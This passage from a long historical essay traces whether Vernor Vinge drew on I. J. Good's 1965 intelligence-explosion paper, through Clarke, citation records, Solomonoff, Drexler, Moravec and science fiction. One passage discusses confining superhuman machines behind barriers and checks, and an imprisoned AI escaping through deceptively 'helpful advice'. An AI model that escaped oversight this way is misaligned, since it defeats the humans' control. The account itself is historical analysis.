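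He was about to look for old issues in the New York Public Library when he remembered that he owned the 1999 collection, where he found the article. His post therefore mixes what he remembered with what he had just reread. He quotes two long passages, one on the population joke and one on the distant future of people and machines, but never mentions Good, although the article names him. This doesn't show that he had forgotten Good, since he was writing about how frightening such writing can be to ordinary people and had little reason to bring Good up.

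Fehlinger is also an unusual case, since people who forgot the article didn't write to a mailing list about it. His post shows that a reader could remember the article for decades, but not how many readers did.

In September 1999, the journalist Jon Katz did pass on Good's name in *Can Androids Feel Pain?*, a piece for the technology news site Slashdot that drew on the same collection. He called Good "Dr. John Irving Good" and described the android paper as an essay "published a few years ago", though it was more than thirty years old. Clarke had written cautiously about survival, but Katz reported that Good believed humanity's survival "depends on" building intelligent machines, which was accidentally closer to what Good had written.

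Katz left out Good's central argument, about the chain reaction and the last invention, and credited the forecast of ultraintelligent machines to Clarke. After two retellings, Good appeared as someone who asked whether androids feel pain and thought people needed clever machines to survive.

### What Vinge could have taken from Clarke

Vinge could easily have read the article in 1968. He was in his twenties and already writing science fiction, and Clarke was one of the most famous authors in the field. But there is no known testimony that he read it.

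Vinge can't have taken the passages he quoted in 1993 from Clarke's article. Clarke printed only the "last invention" line from them, and without the word "ever", which Vinge includes. Clarke also gave no title, volume or page numbers for Good's paper that Vinge could have copied into his reference.

Vinge's comment on the quotation is closer to Clarke's account. Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequences, and he compared people facing an ultraintelligent machine to rabbits and chimpanzees. Clarke had also presented Good as the optimist and answered him by comparing people to animals. Someone who had learned of Good through Clarke might well have kept the impression that Good was too optimistic.

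But anyone who wants to describe minds far above our own is likely to think of animals. Suppose a writer who had read Clarke's article had a 50% chance of making the comparison, and a writer who had not read it had a 40% chance. The resemblance would then multiply the odds that Vinge had read the article by only 1.25, which would raise a 50% probability to about 56%.

Clarke's account also overlaps with Vinge's 1983 column in *Omni*, which described an impenetrable future. Clarke had imagined the machines' culture "going its own unfathomable way" and had written that "History will have come to an end". But he expected people and machines to live side by side without conflict, perhaps for many centuries, much as the Amish live within American society. He thought the machines would adopt goals "wholly incomprehensible to us" only in the long run, whereas Vinge thought people would lose the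 ability to foresee events as soon as greater intelligences appeared.

If Vinge did read the article, he could still be right that he didn't find Good's paper until about the 1990s, because Clarke's details made the paper hard to find. A reader in 1968 would have had Good's name, a college he had left the year before and the shortened title of a different paper. A library catalog would have listed the other paper's full title under "mind-body", if it listed chapters in edited books at all. Clarke could have given Vinge the idea, and even Good's name, more than twenty years before Vinge saw the paper.

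## Citations in research papers and in books about the future

Someone who learned Good's name from Clarke still needed a reference to find the 1965 paper, and other writers rarely gave one. Researchers seem to have seldom cited the paper before 1993, as is commonly claimed, although there is no exact figure. Several AI researchers wrote about machines outgrowing human intelligence in those years, apparently without citing Good.

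### Counting the citations

PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 50 works that cite Good's paper:

| Period | Entries |
|---|---|
| 1965–1969 | 0 |
| 1970s | 1 |
| 1980s | 0 |
| 1990s | 0 |
| 2000s | 4 |
| 2010s | 30 |
| 2020s | 13 |
| "Forthcoming", no year | 2 |

The only entry from before 1993 is Good's own 1975 article in the journal *Synthese* on the odds of hypotheses. The next is John Stewart's 2000 book about evolution. On this evidence, nobody but Good cited the paper in the first 35 years after it appeared.

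The real number must be higher, because Vinge's 1993 essay gives a full reference to the paper and isn't on the list. An index can record a citation only if it has the citing work's references in machine-readable form. That is less likely for an old book than for a recent article, and most magazines print no references. No index of this kind would include Clarke's *Playboy* article, because he named Good but not the paper.

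The list also stops at exactly 50 entries, which looks like a display limit, so some older works may have been cut off. It includes the same article on confining AI twice, once with a date and once as forthcoming, and an article on genetic drift that may be there by mistake.

A simple calculation shows how much an empty record can tell us. Suppose an index has a chance *r* of recording any given citation from before 1993, and that other people cited the paper *n* times in those years. The chance that the index records none of them is

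(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If *r* is 10%, twenty citations would all be missing from the list about 12% of the time, so the list can't rule out twenty. If *r* is 50%, even five would all be missing only 3% of the time. The list is therefore good evidence that there weren't hundreds of early citations, but there could still have been a dozen.

OpenAlex and Google Scholar cover far more of science and computing, so they should turn up more. But they have the same trouble with old books, and anyone searching them has to allow for faulty records and for the two dates that bibliographies give the paper. PhilArchive's record, for example, misspells the name of Morris Rubinoff, one of the volume's editors, as "Ruminoff", though Vinge's reference spells it correctly.

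Citations can multiply quickly once a few prominent people use a paper, as the later figures show. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published a long article on the Singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and credited Good with the basic argument. Nine of the list's entries date from 2012, and four of those appeared in the same journal. In the abstract of one of the four, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter writes that the idea took decades to spread from science fiction to popular science magazines and then to serious philosophers.

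Modern bibliographies can hide that delay. The *AI risk bibliography draft*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, begins with an 1863 article by the novelist Samuel Butler, followed by Good's 1959 report and his 1965 paper, so a reader may assume that everyone interested in the subject had always known about Good.

### The brain theory and the explosion

People could also cite the paper for its subassembly theory of the brain, without caring about an intelligence explosion. In his introduction, Good writes that the first ultraintelligent machine will probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that the theory will explain part of its behavior. He applies the theory only to the first machine, because ultraintelligent machines will design the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

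(Good's question is close to Vinge's view that people can't see past the Singularity. He didn't quote it, which is another small sign that he was working from extracts in 1993.)

Separating the two uses would require reading each citing passage. An author who discusses the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, machines designing better machines, the last invention or Good's forecast is citing the paper for the intelligence explosion, while one who discusses cell assemblies or recall is citing it for its theory of the brain. Good's 1975 article probably fits neither group, since its title suggests that he was citing the paper's material on probability and information.

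None of the 50 titles on PhilArchive's list mentions cell assemblies or memory. This is expected in a philosophy archive and doesn't show that psychologists ignored Good's brain theory. If a wider index turns up early citations, many of them may well be for that theory. Those citations would have helped people find the paper but done little to spread its argument about machines.

### AI researchers after 1965

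A paper can also go uncited because hardly anyone is writing on its subject. Muehlhauser (2016) studied old forecasts of human-level AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds work on risks from AI. In a collection of 65 forecasts by individuals, he found only three made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three were estimates of when computers would match the brain's computing power. Muehlhauser warns that the people who collected the forecasts mostly knew the same circle of people and may have missed others. But even if they missed nine forecasts out of ten, there were still few that might naturally have cited Good.

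He thinks researchers avoided the subject after about 1973 partly because their earlier predictions had failed. In 1976 the AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". In 1984 McDermott moderated a discussion of how to prevent an "AI Winter", a collapse of confidence in the field after too many promises.

Researchers were trying to make people forget forecasts like Good's. In 1959 he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. The AI programs that sold well in the early 1980s were expert systems, which apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow problem. People selling them had little reason to mention a machine that would make all other inventors unnecessary.

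Still, some people wrote about machines overtaking humans. In 1966, Minsky wrote that programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement" would start "a rapid evolutionary process". His next sentence describes a machine that improves "both itself and its model of itself". When Clarke quoted that sentence in Playboy two years later, he replaced those words with an ellipsis.

Clarke may therefore have taken his "chain reaction" from Minsky rather than Good, unless he copied a quotation that someone else had shortened. Borrowing from Minsky would explain why Clarke's version begins with merely intelligent machines, and why he describes it before he introduces Good. It would also mean that Playboy's readers saw two arguments joined together, with only the second credited to Good.

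John von Neumann, who died in 1957, had described something similar even earlier. He suggested that above a "critical size", automata could build other automata more complex than themselves, in a process that could become "explosive". Good also wrote of a critical size and an explosion in his 1959 report, so he may have known of von Neumann's idea. Because such ideas predate the 1965 paper, a book in which machines build better machines may not have drawn on it.

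In 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a Stanford robot called Shakey, which included the idea of a sudden runaway. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. It would then educate itself to genius level in a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky denied saying this, and others whom Darrach interviewed complained of invented quotations. The runaway in the article, like Clarke's, would take only months. Good's name does not appear in the long passage that Muehlhauser quotes from the article.

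In *Possible Forms of Intelligence*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1971) asked whether people would develop programs more intelligent than themselves and answered "very likely yes, unless we decide not to for some reason". His argument is simpler than Good's because it doesn't require machines to design better machines. He saw no limit on machine intelligence short of the human level, and once machines reached that level, faster computers and larger memories would let them do more intellectual work than the whole human race. He refused to give a date because he thought the field might be as far from its goal as the space program was before Newton.

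McCarthy was writing about communication with other civilizations, a subject on which Good had already published several articles. When McCarthy raises the question of superhuman programs, he refers to science-fiction stories in which people merge with machines, but he doesn't name Good.

### Michie and McCorduck

Donald Michie, who like Good had been at Bletchley Park, is the AI researcher most likely to have cited the paper. In 1972 he surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that. More than half therefore expected human-level machines within 50 years, so they should have been interested in Good's argument. But the survey didn't ask what would happen after machines reached human level, which is the subject of that argument.

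Michie and Johnston (1984) argued in *The Creative Computer* that computers could create new knowledge and would eventually help to end poverty, hunger and disease. They ended their introduction by warning that without this technology "we may have no future at all", which is very close to Good's opening claim about human survival. Michie could have got the idea from Good, though many people worried about survival in 1984.

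Michie and Johnston's view of control also partly resembles Good's. They feared that computer systems would become too complicated for the people in charge of them, so they wanted machines that worked in ways people could follow. Good's proviso about control likewise depends on a machine that can explain things to people. But Good was worried about a machine much cleverer than its owners, while Michie and Johnston were worried about any machine that people couldn't understand, even a stupid one.

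Michie and Johnston even discuss programs that write programs. By their figures, the computing power a given sum could buy would grow a millionfold between 1955 and 1985, while a programmer's productivity would grow only 3.6 times. They therefore wanted systems that could write software from a general description of what the user needed. Good had suggested in 1951 that a machine able to program itself might cross the threshold to superior intelligence, but Michie and Johnston treat automatic programming in their opening chapter as a remedy for a shortage of staff.

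Michie and Johnston thank many people, but not Good, and his name doesn't appear in the introduction or the discussion of automatic programming. He may appear later, most likely in the last chapter, "Inventing For All Mankind", but this is unconfirmed. William Morrow published the book in New York as *The knowledge machine* (Michie and Johnston 1985), so Vinge could easily have come across it.

Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), might also cite Good's paper, but this is unconfirmed. Muehlhauser uses a later edition as a source on the quarrel over the *Life* article and the mood at MIT in the 1970s, but he takes Good's forecasts from Good's own publications. This is at most weak evidence that McCorduck didn't quote them.

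### Solomonoff's equations

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) is the clearest case of a paper that reaches a conclusion similar to Good's without citing him. Ray Solomonoff, an American machine learning researcher, set out a series of milestones. One was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and another was a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. He then asked how long it would take to get from there to machines with many times the capacity of all computer scientists.

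His model has two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, including machines that do the work of scientists, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If *R* is the rate of spending on new machines, then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*,

because money buys more artificial scientists when computing is cheap. The second equation is

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*,

because a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set *A* at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years.

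Dividing one equation by the other shows that *x* grows with the square of *c*, and substituting this back gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

When growth depends on *c*², each doubling takes less time than the last, and *c* reaches infinity at a definite date. If growth were proportional to *c*, the community would grow exponentially but always stay finite.

For this example, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about 100 million after forty years. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on makes *R* equal to 0.1, and *c* becomes infinite about 11 years later, around 2036. With ten times the spending, *c* becomes infinite in less than five years.

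He didn't believe in the infinity, because such a result usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. He expected the community to grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. He also saw that the model holds only if computing keeps getting cheaper, which in the past had required a series of new technologies.

Solomonoff's model gives a rate for the explosion, which Good's famous paragraph does not, but it describes a different kind of explosion. Good begins with one machine that is already far better than people at design, whereas Solomonoff begins with thousands of machines that are about as good as people and whose advantage comes from being numerous, cheap and increasingly fast. Chalmers later called this a "speed explosion" to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion. In an afterthought, Solomonoff moved a little closer to Good by suggesting that one large machine would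 achieve much more than an equivalent number of separate minds, because its parts could share all their information.

The article cites work by Douglas Lenat, Minsky, a group around the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, and Solomonoff himself, but nothing by Good. Solomonoff could have heard of Good and still left him out, because all four references concern current research on learning and problem solving, and he cited no earlier forecasts. Still, the article shows that someone could publish a mathematical theory of runaway machine progress in 1985 without mentioning the 1965 paper. Vinge doesn't list Solomonoff's article among his sources. He could easily have missed it, since it took up five pages of a management journal.

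### Books and magazines for general readers

Christopher Evans's *The Mighty Micro* (1979) is the popular book most likely to contain Good's argument. Evans had recorded his interview with Good six years earlier, and in the book he writes about "ultra-intelligent" machines, Good's word with a hyphen. A web copy of Good's introduction spells the word both ways in its first two sentences, so the hyphen doesn't show where Evans got it. Since Evans knew Good, he may have drawn on conversation as much as on print.

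Much of the book is a history of the computer, and Evans also covers early retirement and the spread of information. The book is a better candidate than the British television series based on it because it had an American edition, *The Micro Millennium*. It is unconfirmed whether Evans quotes Good's definition or his line about the last invention.

*Intelligence in the Universe*, by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, came out in 1966, the same year Ordway met Good at Kubrick's studio. The book would have gone to press soon after Good's paper appeared, if not before, so MacGowan and Ordway had little time to learn of the paper from print. Clarke quoted from the book in 1968, but he presents that passage and Good's remarks separately, with Minsky in between, and gives no hint that he found one through the other. Whether the book mentions Good is unconfirmed.

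Magazine readers could find the idea of machine successors in a form almost opposite to Good's. In 1978, Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* predicted that a new species, probably made of silicon, would surpass people. The essay presented this as a continuation of evolution, in which man had succeeded *Homo erectus*, and suggested that it would take about a million years. It didn't include machines that design better machines, so it had nothing to make the change sudden. The essay could have prepared readers for the idea that people would not always be the most intelligent species, but nobody could have reconstructed Good's argument from it.

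### Vinge's list of sources

Vinge's references are the most useful guide to what he had read. A blog reprinted the fuller version of his list as *Bibliography of the Singularity* (Vinge 2010). It has 32 entries, including nine nonfiction books, any of which might have led him to Good.

In the same list, his entry for the philosopher John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" names the anthology *The Mind's I* as "my source for this reference". The entry for Good has no such note, so he probably didn't copy that reference from a book.

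Gunther Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) is the oldest of the nine. Stent, a molecular biologist, argued that progress in the arts and sciences was coming to an end. Vinge uses his argument to describe what might happen if the Singularity never comes, with powerful hardware but nothing that wakes up. He adds that Stent says on page 137 that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast. Stent published four years after Good's paper and a year after Clarke's article, so he could have had Good in mind. Whether he names Good is unconfirmed, and page 137 is the obvious page to check.

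*The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), by John Barrow and Frank Tipler, is about the place of life in the universe. Tipler was known for arguing that an advanced civilization would fill the galaxy with self-copying machines, so he and Barrow had reason to be interested in Good's 1965 paper and his articles on extraterrestrial life. It is unconfirmed whether the book cites the paper or the articles.

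Vinge uses Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) mainly for its estimates of computing power. Vinge reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Moravec also made an argument that didn't rely on Good. He pointed out that evolution took about 300 million years each to get from the first neurons to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates, and from simple vertebrates to people. Technology had gone from electronic switches in 1920 to computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" in 1980. If the steps stay equal, the next one comes in about 2010.

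Whether *Mind Children* cites Good is unconfirmed. A search of the book would not settle what part Moravec played in keeping the paper known, because he and Vinge had been in touch since 1982 and could have discussed Good without writing it down.

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is the most interesting of the nine, because Vinge mentions Good when discussing it. Drexler thought people could use superhuman machines safely by surrounding them with rules or physical barriers and examining what they produced. Vinge comments, "This is I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, with a dose of caution."

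Whether Drexler cites Good is unconfirmed. The comparison is Vinge's own, and Vinge would probably have said so if Drexler had named Good as the source of the idea. The sentence shows that in 1993 Vinge thought of Good's machine as something that people would build, question and profit from, but it doesn't show where he learned of it.

The comparison is also a little unfair to Good, whose control proviso is itself a precaution. But Good's precaution depends on the machine's cooperation, while under Drexler's scheme people don't have to trust the machine as long as they can check its results. Checking works well for problems like factoring a number, where anyone can multiply the factors to confirm the answer. It works much less well for the design of a new machine, because an engineer could examine every part and still fail to see what the whole would do. Vinge's imprisoned thinker gets free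 this way, by giving "helpful advice" that does more than the masters realize.

Vinge dropped the comparison from the magazine version of the essay, but he seems to have changed his mind. *satchlj's shortform* quotes a passage that includes it, from a version worded slightly differently from the NASA text.

These are the works by other people that seem most likely to have pointed Vinge to Good:

| Work | Reason to suspect a link | Does it cite Good? |
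|---|---|---|
| MacGowan and Ordway (1966) | Ordway met Good | Unconfirmed |
| Stent (1969) | On Vinge's list, with a page on transhuman intelligence | Unconfirmed |
| Evans (1979) | Interviewed Good and used his term | Unconfirmed |
| McCorduck (1979) | A history of AI | Unconfirmed |
| Michie and Johnston (1984) | Michie knew Good | Not in the introduction; otherwise unconfirmed |
| Solomonoff (1985) | Describes runaway progress | No |
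| Barrow and Tipler (1986) | On Vinge's list | Unconfirmed |
| Drexler (1986) | On Vinge's list, and Vinge compares him with Good | Unconfirmed |
| Moravec (1988) | On Vinge's list, and Moravec knew Vinge | Unconfirmed |

Whether the other five nonfiction books on Vinge's list cite Good is also unconfirmed. They are Minsky's *Society of Mind*, Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*, Freeman Dyson's *Infinite in All Directions*, and books on the history of life by A. G. Cairns-Smith and by Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan. Minsky's is the most likely to cite Good, since Clarke had paired the two men in both the novel and the *Playboy* article.

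No pre-1993 work by another author is known to contain both passages that Vinge quoted. Evans's book comes closest on present evidence, but the only certain fact about its wording is that he used Good's term.

A book could still have led Vinge to the paper without containing either passage. If he was looking for precursors and saw the paper cited, perhaps in the notes to Drexler or Moravec, he could have looked it up in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers* at a university library. This would fit his statement that he found the paper in about the 1990s, since both books were then fairly new and he was using them.

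Finding such a line would still leave some doubt. Suppose each of the nine books had only a one in ten chance of citing Good. The chance that at least one of them did would be

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%.

Someone who searches enough books on the future of intelligence will probably find a citation of Good, whether or not Vinge noticed one.

Vinge didn't think the idea had spread through research papers. When he writes that "recognition of the cataclysm spread" from the 1960s to the 1980s, he cites his own column in *Omni* and three works of science fiction.

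## Science-fiction writers and online discussion groups

The three works of science fiction were Vinge's own story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), Hannes Alfvén's novel *The End of Man?*, and Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983). Vinge may not have needed Good's paper, because he could have reached the idea by reading and writing fiction. In 1987, before the date he later gave for finding the paper, he described reaching the idea in almost exactly that way. Good had contacts among science-fiction writers, and a version of his word "ultraintelligent" appeared in at least one science-fiction magazine, but there is no evidence that any of these writers passed his argument on to Vinge.

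### *The Scientist Speculates*

*The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962) had a better chance of reaching science-fiction writers than Good's 1965 paper, because some of them wrote for it. The anthology collects 123 "partly-baked ideas" on subjects from telepathy to road accidents. In his introduction, Good writes, "It is often better to be stimulating and wrong than boring and right." Clarke contributed some "astronomical brainstorms", and the science-fiction writer John T. Phillifent contributed a piece called "Nylon Uppertights". Good also reprinted an article by Isaac Asimov from the magazine *Fantasy and Science Fiction*, though Asimov could have given permission without reading the book.

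The editors received all the papers in 1961, so Clarke had dealt with Good or one of his co-editors about five years before Good gave his interview for *2001*. This makes it more likely that Clarke suggested Good for the film. Minsky was involved even earlier. When Good was thinking of a periodical, Minsky suggested that a book would be easier to organize. Minsky and Oliver Selfridge then handled many of the American submissions.

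The chapter on artificial intelligence was easy to miss because it is number 65 and comes under sociology, economics and games, although the book has a separate part on minds and cybernetics. Some readers value the anthology for other material. Elena & Fabrice's Web, which lists the American edition from Basic Books, calls it a "strange book" of crazy ideas, jokes and occasional deep content, and singles out a paradox about quantum mechanics by the physicist Eugene Wigner.

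Anyone who found the chapter would have had material for several stories. Good imagines the first two intelligent machines, one American and one Russian, meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect themselves into a single machine. He calls this "a possible route to world government" and wants the United Nations to be in charge of the combined machine. If machine intelligence has a limit, he thinks specially bred men and women might bring about the explosion in science instead.

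One passage by Good closely resembles part of Vinge's 1993 essay. Good writes that machines would have an advantage over human committees, which have to use "the slow medium of speech". He thinks that if the machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether they counted as one or many. Vinge likewise expects superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and suggests distinguishing self from others by the "bandwidth of connection", meaning how much information passes between them. He makes this suggestion in the same sentence as one of his references to Good's Meta-Golden Rule.

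But Vinge had another reason to be thinking about merged minds. In a *Lightspeed* interview, he says he had noticed that the group minds in many stories, including Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker*, nearly always had a very large number of members. So for his 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he invented the Tines, doglike animals whose packs of a few members each form a single intelligent mind. Having just written that novel, Vinge did not need Good to suggest that a mind's boundaries depend on how well its parts communicate. The resemblance is therefore only slight evidence that Vinge had read the chapter.

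Good's "A Problem for the Hedonist", which is about a page long, may discuss the Meta-Golden Rule. No title in the anthology's table of contents mentions the rule.

Good writes that one objection to publishing partly-baked ideas is that someone who develops an idea might get all the credit, instead of the more imaginative person who gave it away. He recommends joint credit where it is due, and proposes a theory of assigning credit called "kudology". He also says that an idea with nowhere to appear in print tends to get lost unless its "saintly or drunken originator" gives it away in conversation. Conversation leaves no citation, so if Good's argument reached science-fiction writers that way, there may be nothing in print to show it.

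### Good's name in the magazines

The January 1979 *Omni* interview and Good's letters in the magazine that year are the only confirmed appearances of his name in a magazine that regularly printed science fiction. A bibliographic record of the interview issue, Omni (1979), lists Ben Bova as fiction editor. Bova had previously edited *Analog*, which published "Bookworm, Run!", so at least one influential science-fiction editor had good reason to see the interview. There is no sign that he discussed it with Vinge.

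Good's term soon appeared in another magazine. Amazing Stories (1980) introduced its November issue by promising readers visions of "time warps, the ultra-intelligent machine, bewitching medical artistry" and an inflation fighter of the future. The editors evidently expected readers to understand "ultra-intelligent machine" without explanation, as they would "time warps". The announcement doesn't mention Good, so a reader could have picked up the idea without learning who had named it.

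The editors could have taken the word from Clarke's essay in Playboy, from Evans, or from someone who had read either. They could also have coined it themselves, since "ultra" goes in front of many adjectives. The announcement shows that the term was in use by 1980, but not that anyone at the magazine knew Good's argument about machines designing better machines.

It is unconfirmed whether *Analog* or *New Worlds* ever mentioned Good. A mention in *Analog* would matter most, because Vinge evidently followed the magazine for a long time. He sold it a story in 1966, and his sources for the 1993 essay include two other pieces of fiction from it, Frank Herbert's *Dune* from the 1960s and Bear's "Blood Music" from 1983. According to Locus' *Vernor Vinge* (2008), the British magazine *New Worlds* published his first story, "Apartness", in 1965, but a single sale is weaker evidence that he read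 it regularly.

Readers could also come across the idea of runaway machine intelligence outside science-fiction magazines. In his *Life* article, Darrach (1970) recalls smiling nervously at the disputed forecast he attributed to Minsky, like someone "taken in by a clever piece of science fiction".

### "Bookworm, Run!" and Campbell's letter

Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in *Analog* in March 1966. In notes for his 2005 talk, he describes its hero as the first experimental subject, a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. He lists it as a story about Intelligence Amplification, in which the extra intelligence comes from linking a brain to a computer. Good's argument is different because it has people building a separate machine that designs its successor.

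Vinge probably wrote his story about Intelligence Amplification too early to have drawn on the 1965 paper. He told Lightspeed that it was the first he "ever wrote that sold". If he meant this literally, he wrote it before "Apartness", and so by 1965 at the latest. Good's paper came out that year in an expensive volume for specialists, so Vinge would have had to read it almost immediately. But he may have been speaking loosely. In 2003 he told Blaschke, who interviewed him for the online magazine *Strange Horizons*, only that it was the first story he sold in the United States. He could also have read Good's IBM report or anthology, which were available before 1965.

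The story matters mainly for what Vinge learned from trying to follow it up, which he explained in a note in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. *Vinge's Law*, an online guide to writing about characters cleverer than their authors, reprints two paragraphs of the note. Vinge writes that the "important" story would have been a sequel about the first amplified human, which he never wrote. He did once try "something similar", but John W. Campbell, then the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

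By Vinge's account, there was no sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", though people sometimes remember this as Campbell refusing one. The letter's date is unknown, but Campbell died in 1971, so Vinge had run into the problem by then.

Campbell objected that an author can't convincingly show how a superhuman character thinks without thinking as well as the character does. Vinge took this to mean that writers should keep such characters offstage, or deal with them as children or in disguise. He writes that he had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He reasoned that if a writer can't describe what a superhuman mind would do, a forecaster can't predict it either, and that human history reaches "a kind of singularity" once such minds exist.

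That step makes sense within limits. Someone who can't work out a grandmaster's next move can still predict that the grandmaster will win. Similarly, people might foresee some of what superhuman minds achieve without knowing how they do it, but even that is difficult when nobody knows what those minds want.

The note is valuable evidence because it appeared in 1987, six years before the essay, when Vinge had no list of precursors to draw up and no reason to defend his originality against Good. In it, he describes a route to the idea of the Singularity that starts from a story and doesn't depend on Good. But he was recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and he already had the concept when he explained where it came from. He may have seen in his early story a lesson that he only fully worked out later.

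### Anderson, Alfvén and "True Names"

The older fiction Vinge credits also suggests that his ideas came through stories. Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" appeared in the magazine *If* in March 1962. In his 2005 notes, Vinge calls it the earliest story he knows in which linking a brain to a computer amplifies intelligence. It is therefore a precedent for the central device of "Bookworm, Run!", and Vinge had grown up reading Anderson.

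Vinge lists Alfvén's novel next to Good's paper under the heading of successful AI research. Alfvén published it under the name Olof Johannesson. The English translation has a 1966 copyright date and first appeared as *The Tale of the Big Computer*. Vinge cites the 1969 American paperback, titled *The End of Man?*. A science-fiction reader could have bought that paperback far more easily than volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*.

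Vinge also treats Good and Alfvén differently in 1993. He presents Good as an example of what some people recognized in the 1960s, and Alfvén as an example of how that recognition spread afterwards. The two works appeared at almost the same time, so he can't have chosen this order by date alone. He may have wanted a quotation that stated the argument, which is easier to take from a paper than from a novel.

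Vinge's novella "True Names" (1981) contains an artificial mind, but his 1993 essay cites it for an idea almost opposite to an intelligence explosion. Vinge thinks people might be able to make a machine equal to a human on inadequate hardware if they were willing to accept "an artificial being who was literally slow". Good's machine is dangerous partly because progress speeds up once it exists. A very slow mind would be a poor designer of successors, at least until it ran on a faster computer.

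By contrast, the change in Bear's "Blood Music" is extremely fast. Vinge cites the story in 1993 for its picture of major changes in "a matter of hours", and in 2005 he uses it to illustrate a transition of perhaps less than 100 hours. It appeared in *Analog* in June 1983, five months after Vinge's own column in *Omni*, and could have served as his model for a sudden runaway.

### The 1982 panel

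Vinge first used "singularity" in his sense at the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Carnegie Mellon University. He recalled in Lightspeed that the panel included Minsky and the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. He argued that what followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". In his example, Mark Twain, brought forward in time, could understand the modern world within a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought he probably came up with the comparison between the singularity and a black hole while he was speaking.

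He claimed little credit for anything except the name. He said that superhuman AI was implicit in work going back at least to the 1950s, and that the idea that people could not understand it "was probably lurking out there too".

Minsky's presence on the panel gave Vinge a chance to hear about Good well before the 1990s. Minsky had helped with *The Scientist Speculates*, and Clarke had paired him with Good in a famous novel. Minsky could have mentioned Good if the conversation turned to who first thought of superhuman machines. But he had written about self-improving programs himself, so he could also have discussed the subject without mentioning anyone else. No known account of the panel includes Good's name.

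Even if Minsky did mention Good, Vinge had already come to the problem through his fiction. He told Blaschke that he had written stories "about this sort of thing" before 1982.

### Usenet, the Extropians and the readers of the draft

By 1993 Vinge could look for old papers by asking thousands of programmers and science-fiction readers at once on Usenet, a worldwide collection of online discussion groups. In the essay he credits its "group mind" with keeping computer systems running. He also recalls that when he began writing, his ideas took decades to "percolate into the cultural consciousness", and estimates that the delay had since shrunk to about eighteen months.

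Vinge titled his essay's reference list "Annotated Sources [and an occasional plea for bibliographical help]", and he had already used "the net" to look for the Meta-Golden Rule. So he, or someone acting for him, must have asked about the rule before he finished the essay. That request is the most useful missing document from these years, because a mention of the 1965 paper in it would show that Vinge already had the paper, and a reply giving the reference would show how he got it.

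No such message has been found, and neither has any Usenet message from before 1993 that discusses Good's argument. This is only weak evidence that none existed, because archives of early Usenet are incomplete and Vinge could have asked by private email.

The Extropians are another plausible route, because they were interested in superhuman intelligence and had both a magazine and a mailing list before 1993. It is unconfirmed whether either mentioned Good before Vinge's talk. Fehlinger's message to the list about Clarke's article came too late, in 2001. Mentions of Good after the talk are weak evidence for this route, since their writers could have learned about him from Vinge. Locus calls Vinge's 1993 essay "hugely influential among SF writers", and it was probably at least as influential among Extropians.

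Vinge thanks John Carroll of San Diego State University, where Vinge taught, and Howard Davidson of the computer company Sun Microsystems for discussing his draft. Either could have suggested Good's paper, but Vinge thanks them only for discussion, and he usually acknowledged help with references, as he did with Robert Bradbury in 2005. The draft may also have included the quotation from Good before they saw it.

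At least one other person probably commented on the draft. In the essay, Vinge mentions an "informal reviewer" who warned that amplifying individual humans would create a sinister elite. He adds that people carry "evolutionary baggage", so a mind built from scratch might be more benign. In 2005 he credited nearly the same argument to his friend Mike Gannis, who thought human brains carry "millions of years of bloody baggage". Gannis may have been the reviewer, or may have made the argument in another conversation.

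The science-fiction writer Charles Platt may also have told Vinge about Good's paper. Vinge cites a private communication from him for the observation that AI enthusiasts had been predicting superhuman machines for thirty years. Someone who knew that much about old forecasts might well have known Good's, which was published about thirty years earlier. But if Platt did send Vinge the reference, it's odd that Vinge credited him only with the general observation.

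### Telling independent invention from early influence

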